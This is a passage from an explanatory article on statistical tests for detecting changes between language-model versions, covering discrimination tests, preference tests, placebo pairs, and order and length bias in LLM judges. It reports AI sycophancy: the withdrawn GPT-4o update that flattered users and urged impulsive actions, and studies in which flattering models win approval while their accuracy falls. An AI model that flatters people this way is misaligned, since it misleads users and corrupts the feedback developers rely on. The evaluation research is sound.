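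The tetrad test can lose a good deal of sensitivity and still outperform the triangle test. If d′ is 0.9 in the triangle test, the extra sample in the tetrad would have to reduce it to 0.63, equivalent to 42% more noise, before the two tests needed the same number of trials. *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2012) found that the tetrad test remained more powerful despite a reduction in d′, even though children might be expected to struggle with four samples. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that the greater memory load lowered d′, but not by enough to cancel the advantage. In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (Hautus, van Hout and colleagues, 2022), the average d′ did not differ significantly between the two tests, although only seven judges took part.

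Researchers disagree more about the specified tetrad, in which assessors pick the two samples out of four that are strongest in a named quality. Ennis and Jesionka advised against it because its theoretical advantage over 2-AFC is so small that a little extra noise would eliminate it. But when Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2013) compared the two tests on a large scale in *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test*, they found the specified tetrad significantly more sensitive. Their estimates implied that one specified tetrad is worth more than two 2-AFC trials, though they said this needed further investigation. Noise is also a concern when comparing the tetrad with two-sample tests that don't name a quality. In *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, Ennis and Christensen (2014) calculated that the tetrad is in theory more powerful than asking people to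 rate how different two samples are, but that enough extra noise could reverse the order.

For food, the evidence favors the tetrad over the triangle test. It is weaker evidence about text, because comparing four 500-word answers takes much more effort than comparing four sips.

### When every sample is different

The odd spoonful in a triangle test stands out mainly because of its recipe, since spoonfuls from one jar barely differ. Answers from one model version can vary enough to mislead the rater. For example, when a developer asks for a dinner recipe, the old version might suggest lentil soup the first time and mushroom risotto the second, while the new version suggests lentil soup and praises the user for asking. A sensible rater will wrongly pick the risotto as the odd one out, because the old version's two answers differ more than the versions do.

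An odd-one-out test on text therefore measures whether a change is large compared with ordinary sampling variation. This is sometimes useful to know, because users are unlikely to notice a change in a single conversation if it is lost in that variation. But the test is poor at detecting a small increase in a harmful behavior. The instruction also has to change, because three text samples are nearly always all different. Frijters found that assessors often perceive all three samples as different even in the original test, and suggested asking which two are most similar.

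The number of ways answers can vary also matters. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, treat each impression as a point in a space of several dimensions rather than a number on one scale. In their model, a rater in a triangle test finds the two points closest together and picks the third, while a rater in a duo-trio test picks the point nearest to the reference. With two or more dimensions, the probability of a correct answer in the triangle test has no simple formula, so they trained small neural networks to approximate it. They developed these methods for color experiments, which have at most three dimensions.

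Text probably has many more. Suppose answers vary independently in ten qualities, with equal noise in each, and the versions differ by a d′ of 0.9 in only one. If raters weigh all ten equally, the duo-trio model predicts 52.8% correct answers instead of 56.8%, and a developer would need about 1,950 trials instead of 342. A 2-AFC test on the quality that differs would still need 28. Real raters don't weigh ten qualities equally, and they may soon learn which ones to ignore, so this example illustrates the risk but not its likely size.

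No published study appears to have given people a triangle, duo-trio, tetrad or same-different test with answers from two versions of one language model. The closest experiments tested whether raters could tell different writers apart, and differences between writers may be much larger than those between successive versions of one model. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), experts either picked ChatGPT's answer when it was paired with a human's or judged one text at a time. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) used models as raters and asked them either whether they had written an answer or which of several answers was theirs. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and models both distinguished human answers from AI answers better than chance, and d′ differed markedly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

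In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) compared language models with quantized copies, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and trained the 16-bit models to recognize which version had written a text. After training, one of these models, Qwen3-32B, identified the source of a single text 38% of the time, against 33% for guessing. It did better when asked which of several texts came from a named version, scoring 61% with two texts (50% for guessing) and about 60% with three (33% for guessing). Almost all of this success came from the 4-bit copies. The models could not reliably tell 8-bit text from 16-bit text, which agrees with *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where trained text classifiers did no better than guessing on 8-bit copies of four other models.

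These results suggest that direct comparison helps with text as it does with food. They do not show how well an odd-one-out test would work, because the models always had a named target to look for, and the three texts came from three different copies. Quantization also differs from fine-tuning, and a model trained on thousands of labeled examples is not a typical rater.

The advantage of comparing answers side by side may not hold for every quality or scale. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compared ways of evaluating four chatbots and found that, for most qualities, rating individual conversations on a numbered scale was more sensitive than choosing between two conversations. Unlike a forced choice, ratings can record how much better one conversation was than the other.

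Developers can also reduce sampling variation by choosing different prompts. *Forty Questions* (2026) asks models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". A model that gives an unusual answer tends to give it again, and forty answers were enough to identify which of 94 models had written them 92.5% of the time. The paper proposes using these answers to check, among other things, whether the model behind a name has changed. This check could detect a new version that raters reading long answers would miss, but a different answer to "Name a color" doesn't show whether the new version flatters people more.

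Researchers could also keep the long answers and compare many of them at once. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers who change a model's input should compare distributions of answers, since each answer is a single draw from a distribution. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes what amounts to a triangle test without a human rater. A program takes three texts, two of them from one source, and measures the distance between each pair. It records whether the two texts from the same source are the closest pair, the middle one or the furthest apart. If the sources don't differ, each result should occur a third of the time. A program can repeat this for thousands of triangles, which makes the test's low power less of a problem, but it can only detect differences that its distance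 measure picks up. A measure based on topic would group the two lentil soups together, just as the rater did.

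## What can a preference result miss?

Asking raters which answer they prefer detects a difference about as well as a 2-AFC test when most of them share a taste, but it can miss a change that every rater notices when their tastes differ.

### Preferences that cancel

Suppose an update makes a model much more effusive, which half the raters enjoy and the other half can't stand. On the scale of preference, d′ is 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, so the first group picks the new version's answer 92% of the time and the second picks it 8% of the time. If both groups make the same number of comparisons, the new version wins half of all comparisons, as it would if nothing had changed.

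A large change can look small even when the groups are unequal in size. If 55% of the raters like the effusiveness (d′ = 2) and 45% dislike it (d′ = −2), the win rate is 54%, which converts to a d′ of 0.15.

Gains and losses on different prompts can cancel too, even when one group of prompts is much smaller than the other. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are everyday requests, on which the new version wins 55% of comparisons. The other 100 are questions about medicines, on which it wins 5%. The new version then wins 495 comparisons in the first group and 5 in the second, for a total of 500 out of 1,000. The developer sees an even result, although the new version has become much worse at answering questions about medicines.

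Sensory scientists do not expect a preference test to rule out such changes. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012 edition, no longer current) states that the method does not address whether people perceive two samples as different, and refers readers to a separate test for that. It also describes preference as dependent on the population sampled rather than intrinsic to the product. A different mix of raters could therefore change the 50% to 60% or 40% without any change to the model.

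A developer can sometimes uncover preferences that cancel out by breaking the results down. If each rater makes 20 comparisons, a rater with no preference will pick the new version between 6 and 14 times about 96% of the time. In the effusiveness example, most raters would pick it about 18 times or about twice. Finding the loss on medicines is harder because the developer has to think of grouping those prompts. If the medicine questions are in a large category called "advice", the loss will be much less visible.

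### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters who agree with each other can also mislead the developer, if they all like the same fault. This seems to have happened when OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy.

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes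 favor more agreeable answers. The company had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Before launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in offline evaluations, in which the developer runs a model on prepared sets of test prompts, and in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-deployment evaluations tracked it.

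OpenAI therefore had to choose between encouraging numbers and a few subjective impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced the company that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

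Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let some users try updates early in an optional "alpha" phase, and publish each update's known limitations. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

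OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B tests and does not separate side-by-side choices from thumbs ratings and usage, so the update's win rate is unknown. But the case does show that measuring users' approval on a small scale before launch did not reveal a serious change in behavior.

The experts' unease was evidence that the model had changed, and the users' reactions were evidence about whether people liked the result, so the two did not really conflict. ASTM excludes trained panelists from preference tests and recommends current or potential consumers of the product instead, because the test measures what consumers like. OpenAI's expert testers were more like a trained panel.

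### Faults that raters like

A preference test adds up everything that raters like and dislike about two answers. Suppose an update makes answers more flattering, which raises raters' overall impression by 0.5 standard deviations of the noise in their impressions. The update also introduces errors, which lower the impression by only 0.3 because raters overlook most of them. The net d′ is 0.2 in favor of the new version, which wins 56% of comparisons. More comparisons would make the developer more certain that raters prefer the new version, but wouldn't help the developer find the errors.

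A preference result is more likely to miss flattery when the developer has trained the model on similar feedback. Training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model more likely to do whatever earns them, whether that is being useful or being agreeable. If the developer then uses approval from similar users to check the result, the check has the same weakness as the training signal, because those users will probably also reward any flattery the model learned.

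*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total; *Science* published the work in 2026 with a third experiment added. In the first, people read about a conflict in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either supported the narrator or did not. In the second, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. In both, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they (or the narrator) were in the right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was lower than in the non-sycophantic condition, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

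Each participant in those experiments rated only one model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is closer to a paired comparison, because participants tried every option before choosing. In this 2026 study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A majority can therefore reward a trait even when raters disagree about it.

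Ratings can also stay similar when accuracy falls sharply. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create several personas. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the model's final answer was right 59.6% of the time without special instructions and 8.7% of the time as a strongly sycophantic persona. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one persona each. Their ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the strongly sycophantic persona and the uninstructed model.

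The participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, so they didn't see the errors that the benchmark had measured. And with about 50 people per persona, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people liked the two equally. Still, a developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no warning that accuracy had fallen.

### Unwelcome changes

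Defenders of preference tests can reply that developers need to know what users prefer, because people choose which chatbot to use and may switch if an update makes theirs safer but unpleasant. Food companies use preference tests for a similar reason. When a company reformulates a product to save money and fears alienating its current users, ASTM suggests that it might accept a false-alarm risk as high as 20% to keep the risk of missing a preference at 1%.

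The persona experiment also supports this reply. Besides the sycophantic personas, Naveed and Fain tested an "objective" one, told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. It was the most accurate under pressure, at 81.9%, but on a five-point scale participants rated it 0.78 points lower than the uninstructed model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. A developer planning to release that persona could have learned from the ratings about a problem that an accuracy benchmark would miss. The researchers could not tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

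Users may not prefer ever more sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found little evidence that market forces or user selection push models toward sycophancy that increasingly distorts judgment. In its experiment, advice from a measurably sycophantic model improved people's average accuracy on questions with an objective answer. The GPT-4o case is consistent with some of this, since user feedback helped reveal the problem after the update had reached everyone. People may enjoy flattery in one answer but tire of it after several days, which a single side-by-side vote cannot measure.

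A developer has good reason to keep the preference test, but should test for known faults separately. Asking raters which of two answers is better and then which is more flattering may not be separate enough. ASTM advises against asking further questions about the same samples, because the first choice may bias the later ones. *Command A*, Cohere's report on its language model, describes a 2025 evaluation in which raters scored each answer on its own and could mark common types of failure before they gave a preference. This order keeps the preference from biasing the failure labels, but marking failures first could still affect which answer raters prefer.

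### Choosing between identical samples

Raters also report preferences between identical options. Sensory scientists study this with placebo pairs, two samples of the same product served as if they might differ.

The largest of these studies, *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), involved more than 2,000 consumers. Participants received pairs of potato chips that were, as far as the researchers knew, identical, and could answer "no preference". Only about 30% chose that answer, wherever it appeared on the response sheet. The other 70% reported preferring one of the two samples. An earlier report had found a split of 40% for each sample and 20% for "no preference", but Jeon and colleagues could not always confirm it.

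How often people choose "no preference" depends on who answers and how the researchers ask. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans. When the researchers offered two or three versions of the option instead of one, its share rose to as much as 60%. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that most participants also reported false preferences for orange juice and chocolate chip cookies (*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, 2008). Inferring preferences from ratings of how much people liked each sample reduced false preferences only slightly.

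One explanation is that the question itself pressures people to state a preference. Someone who receives two samples and a form asking which is better may reasonably assume that the samples differ and that answering "no preference" means they weren't paying attention. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues (2014) changed the instructions and questions to reverse this pressure. Usually, only about 20–35% of consumers report no preference on a placebo pair. With the new instructions, 80–90% did.

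When some choices are false preferences, the others are still useful. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues gave 90 people chips and fruit drinks in three kinds of preference test. Individuals contradicted themselves from one test to the next, but as a group they preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. If false preferences split evenly between the two samples, they move the win rate toward 50% without favoring either one.

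Raters of text also seem reluctant to call a tie. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, annotators could choose "tie" when two answers were indistinguishable in quality, and did so 4.9% of the time. The paired answers were not designed to be equivalent, so many of the preferences may have been real, but a developer cannot determine how many from the low tie rate alone.

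### Ties and the 2-AC model

Developers who do allow ties treat them differently. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards them, while *Command A* counts each one as half a win. In the earlier example, with 80 ties, 14 votes for the new version and 6 for the old, discarding the ties gives a d′ of 0.74, and counting them as half-wins gives 0.14.

The two-alternative choice (2-AC) model avoids both conventions by treating a tie as a response in its own right. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe it as a 2-AFC test with a "no difference" option. As in Thurstone's model, each answer produces a noisy impression. The rater calls a tie if the two impressions are less than a threshold $\tau$ apart, and otherwise picks the answer with the higher one:

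$$P(\text{old}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau-d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{new}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

with ties making up the remainder. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and d′ is 1, raters prefer the old version 14% of the time, call a tie 22% of the time and prefer the new version 64% of the time.

In an R companion to that paper, Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023) show how to calculate $\tau$ and d′ from the counts. The calculation uses the share of votes for the old version and the combined share for the old version and ties, which are 0.06 and 0.86 in the example. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives −2.20 and 1.53. Half the distance between these two numbers is $\tau$, or 1.86. Their average with the sign reversed is d′, or 0.34.

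The estimate of 0.34 lies between the results of the two conventions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.70, so the votes do not quite rule out that raters liked the versions equally. The high threshold means these raters called a tie unless one answer seemed better by nearly twice the noise in a single impression. The potato chip tasters needed a much smaller difference to express a preference. With no difference between the samples and 30% ties, their $\tau$ would be about 0.54.

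Whichever method a developer uses, ASTM says it is always important to report the percentage of "no preference" responses. The number of ties can also reveal opposing preferences that cancel out. Suppose raters with a threshold of 0.54 compare the two versions from the effusiveness example, where half the raters have a d′ of 2 and half have a d′ of −2. Each version gets 44% of the votes. But only 12% are ties, compared with 30% when the versions don't differ, because raters now have real preferences. Discarding the ties would leave the same even split in both cases.

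### Testing a version against itself

To use this sign, the developer needs to know how many ties to expect when nothing has changed. Sensory scientists call the expected pattern of responses to identical samples an identicality norm. The norm varies between kinds of product, so one measured for potato chips can't be used for chatbot answers. A developer can measure a norm for chatbot answers by comparing two batches from the same version.

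The developer might draw 400 prompts and split them randomly in half. For one half, it generates one answer from the old version and one from the new. For the other, it generates two answers from the old version and labels them batch 1 and batch 2. It shuffles all 400 pairs, places each source on the left half the time, and gives the pairs to the same raters with the same instructions, without telling them that some pairs come from a single version. Mixing the pairs also guards against contrast effects, since Kim and colleagues found slight signs that the order of the placebo and real pairs affected responses.

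The two answers in such a placebo pair will usually differ, by design. A rater who prefers lentil soup to mushroom risotto has a real preference between the answers, but that preference isn't evidence of a difference between the versions. The placebo pairs measure how often raters state a preference for this kind of reason or because they feel pressure to choose. Sampled answers differ more than two potato chips do, so raters will probably call fewer ties. Excluding every rater who expresses a preference on a placebo pair would also make little sense here, though *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes this as one use of such pairs in food research.

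Their other use, a significance test, is easier to apply to text. If the raters had the same tie threshold as the potato chip tasters, and the new version divided them as in the effusiveness example, the counts might look like this.

| Pairs | Prefer first source | No preference | Prefer second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, batch 1 and batch 2 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Old version and new version | 88 | 24 | 88 |

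A test of the win rate detects no difference, because the new version won exactly half of the decided comparisons. A chi-square test compares the two rows. If both kinds of pair had the same underlying proportions, each row should contain about 79, 42 and 79 responses. For each of the six cells, the developer squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to 19.5, which chance alone would reach about 6 times in 100,000. The versions almost certainly differ, even though neither is more popular.

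The measured norm has sampling error of its own. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that a test which treats the norm as exactly known raises too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the placebo sample is only as large as the sample being tested, a nominal false-alarm risk of 5% becomes about 22%. With ten times as many placebo pairs, it is still between 6% and 7%. The chi-square test above avoids the problem by accounting for the uncertainty in both rows. Another option is the model in Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, which uses both kinds of pair to estimate the raters' response bias and the size of the difference.

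Ties may be scarce because raters disagree about the change or because the new version has become more erratic. If the new version's impressions on raters vary twice as much as the old version's, with the same average, ties fall from 30% to 19% even though no rater consistently prefers either version. The developer can distinguish the two explanations by adding placebo pairs, in which both responses come from the new version. About 15% of these pairs would tie if the new version is more erratic, compared with about 30% if it only divides opinion.

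## How do presentation order and length distort the result?

Some raters favor an answer because of where it appears. If a developer always shows the new version's answer first, a mild preference for the first slot can give that version a 56% win rate when nothing has changed. Raters may also pick the longer answer whether or not it is better. Varying the order stops order bias from favoring either version, but it doesn't help with length, since an answer is just as long in either slot.

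### Adding order to Thurstone's model

Suppose the answer shown first gets a bonus $c$ in the rater's impression, measured like d′ in units of the noise. The new version's chances of winning are then

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{shown first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'+c}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{win} \mid \text{shown second}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'-c}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A negative $c$ favors the second slot. Davidson and Beaver studied order effects in the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, in work that *DIAL* (2026) cites. Similar effects occur in perception experiments with people. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* explains that when people must say which of two intervals contained a signal, a bias toward one interval inflates their score for signals that occur there.

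If the versions don't differ and $c$ is 1.5, the new version wins 86% of comparisons when shown first and 14% when shown second. If the developer randomizes the order of each pair, the win rate will be about 50%, so the bias will no longer make one version look better.

A bonus for the response shown first makes real differences look smaller, even when each version is shown first equally often. If d′ is 0.2, an unbiased rater picks the new version 55.6% of the time. With a bonus $c$ of 1.5, the new version wins 88.5% of comparisons when shown first and 17.9% when shown second, which averages 53.2%. Converting that average back gives a d′ of 0.11, little more than half the true value. This happens because a slight improvement changes the rater's choice only when the two impressions are nearly equal after the bonus is added, and a large bonus makes such pairs rare.

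When two versions differ only slightly, an order bias of size $c$ multiplies the margin by $e^{-c^2/4}$, which is 0.57 when $c$ is 1.5. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a developer who pools both orders needs about 3.1 times as many ($1/0.57^2$) as with an unbiased rater.

Analyzing the two orders separately recovers much of this loss, because the slot explains about half the variance in the votes and pooling the orders leaves that half in as noise. Applying $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}$ to the two win rates gives 1.70 and −1.30. Their average, 0.20, is d′, and half the distance between them, 1.5, is $c$. The developer then needs only about 1.5 times as many comparisons as with an unbiased rater. Detecting a d′ of 0.2 with 80% power and a one-sided false-alarm risk of 5% takes about 740 comparisons, compared with 1,490 for the pooled analysis and 490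 for an unbiased rater.

| Order bias $c$ | Picks the favored slot when versions are equal | Comparisons needed, pooled | Comparisons needed, order modeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| 1.0 | 76% | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 1.5 | 86% | 3.1× | 1.5× |
| 2.0 | 92% | 7.4× | 2.1× |

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives the same kind of loss for the Bradley–Terry model and tests it on real LLM judges. Leaving order out of the analysis reduces a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality to about $1-D^2$ of its real value, where $D$ is the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the answers are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so it appears to have only about 36% of its real sensitivity. The paper estimates each judge's order bias on one set of questions and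 uses it to predict the loss on another. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses correlated at 0.99.

Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts doesn't fully remove the distortion from order. For one judge, Llama-4-Scout, this left the estimated sensitivity at 54% of the value from an analysis that included order. Leaving order out of the analysis can also change a ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the judges' votes put claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4 when the analysis ignored order. With an order term, GPT-4 came first, as it did in human votes.

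### What a flip rate measures

Developers often look for order bias with a swap test, in which a rater judges the same two answers twice, once in each order. If the rater picks the same slot both times, the verdict has flipped from one answer to the other. The flip rate is an imperfect measure of order bias, but a table in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) labels inconsistency under swapping as positional bias. It reports rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B.

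Even without order bias, a rater who guesses will flip on half of all pairs when the order is swapped, picking the first slot twice on a quarter of the pairs and the second slot twice on another quarter. The rates of 25% and 44% could therefore come from order bias, indecision or both.

The developer can separate order bias from guessing by counting how often a rater picks the first slot in both orders and how often the second. Guessing produces these two kinds of flip equally often. A rater with a $c$ of 1.5 who sees no difference in quality picks the first slot twice on 73% of pairs and the second slot twice on only 2%. The 71-point gap measures the net order bias, because equal numbers of opposite flips cancel out. It equals the first slot's lead across all votes, where the shares round to 86% and 14% but differ by 71 points before rounding.

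A judge that picks the same slot after the two answers are swapped may be favoring that slot or guessing. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in a test of three judges on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements equally well, with each pair shown in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same slot twice on 58 pairs, far more than the 30 expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same slot twice on 32 pairs and the same answer twice on 27, roughly what guessing would produce. All three judges called a tie every time the two answers were exact copies of an ordinary text, so placebo pairs made by copying one answer instead of sampling two would have missed Llama's order bias.

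Repeating a comparison in the same order also measures how inconsistent a judge is. LLM judges can change their verdicts even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found this in both judges it tested, one of which changed its verdict on an individual item about 3% of the time. If a judge's verdicts change almost as often when the order stays the same as when it is reversed, order isn't the main cause.

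### How biased are LLM judges?

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. Four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four LLM judges then compared every pair of summaries of each article in both orders, for a total of 1,200 pairs per judge. Each judge did the whole test twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with it after them. The judges had to choose a winner, and they changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order of the summaries was reversed.

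| Judge | Article placed | Flips | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 33% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 46% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 49% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 25% | 19.3% | 5.9% |
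| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 24% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

GPT-OSS-120b had nearly the same flip rate in both layouts, but the pattern of its flips differed. With the article first, the judge clearly favored the first slot. With the article last, its flips were split almost evenly between the two slots. In that layout, it also changed 15% of its verdicts when given identical prompts again, so indecision could account for more than half of its flips. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts on repetition but flipped on 46% of pairs, so order was clearly the main cause.

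In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the summary placed next to the article, so the direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout as well as on the judge. Moving the user's request from the top of the judge's prompt to the bottom may reverse the bias, and an estimate of $c$ from the old layout would then be wrong.

Allowing the judge to answer "Equal" increased total disagreement in six of the eight settings, counting both flips and pairs that the judge called Equal in only one of the two orders. When the article came first, GPT-5-mini flipped on 13% of pairs instead of 27%, but it called another 26% Equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet its total disagreement in the same setting rose from 53% to 70%.

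Zarei and colleagues got better results by combining two changes. Their judges compared summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. With the changes, the judge analyzed each summary on its own in writing before choosing, which the researchers call reflection, and could answer Equal. Total disagreement fell in every setting, by 44% to 65%, compared with the same four-part judging without either change. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, it fell from 82% to 36%.

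Much of this agreement consisted of ties. The judges called 51% to 67% of the comparisons Equal in both orders, and the same summary won both times in only 9% to 29%. A tie is better than a vote decided by position, but it might hide a small real difference. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the new procedure makes judges more accurate or only more consistent.

Order bias also differs greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) estimated it for three judges on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings. Its parameter β shifts the log-odds of choosing the summary shown first by 2β, so a negative value favors the second slot. Reversing the order changes the sign of this shift for a given summary but leaves the difference in quality unchanged, so results from both orders can separate the two effects.

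| Judge | β | Second slot's share when answers are equal (ties excluded) | Pairs with first slot chosen twice | Pairs with second slot chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively free of order bias, and their credible range for it includes zero. But 106 flips of a fair coin would split as unevenly as 38 to 68 only about once in 200 tries, so the model may have a small bias. GPT-4o-mini favors the second slot, with a bias equivalent to a $c$ of about 1, so a pooled analysis would need 1.6 times as many comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it would need hundreds of times as many, and a developer would do better to change the prompt or the judge than to collect that many votes.

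Changing the task might be enough to change a model's order bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the same Claude model compared answers made up of true and false statements, and its order bias was close to zero (a shift of 0.05 in the log-odds, compared with −4.7 in *BayesJudge*). The prompts also differed, and the estimate comes from only three sets of answers. But the contrast is large enough that a developer should measure order bias with the prompts and kinds of answers planned for the actual comparison.

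Scoring answers one at a time avoids the effect of which answer comes first, but the order of the score options can still affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked judges to choose a score from a list of five descriptions and varied the order of the list. On summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the top description 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the bottom one 31% of the time, compared with 20% if position had no effect. Averaging over a few random orders was about as effective as balancing the orders exactly.

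### Longer answers

Before testing for order bias, Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs when the models wrote without strict length control, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. A win rate of 74% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, so length could easily hide a small difference between versions.

Each summary was meant to be a tenth of the article's length. Asking the models for that many words wasn't enough, because between 40% and 93% of first drafts, depending on the model, missed the target by more than 10%. A program therefore counted the words and sent each draft back until it came close to the target. After that, the winning summary was only about one word longer than the losing one on average, and the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs.

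The drop from 74% to 57% could come from removing the judges' bias toward longer summaries, from removing real differences in content, or from both. A longer summary may include a fact that the shorter one leaves out, and a good judge would reward that. Rewriting a summary to a fixed length also changes what it contains.

### Quality or a taste for length?

In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues showed that comparisons alone can never separate these explanations. Suppose each answer has a quality $q$ and a length $x$, and the judge gives length a weight $w$. If the judge sees answer A first, the log-odds that it prefers A to B are

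$$(q_A - q_B) + w(x_A - x_B) + k,$$

where $k$ is the order bias. Now add some amount $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from $w$. The two changes cancel, so every predicted vote stays the same.

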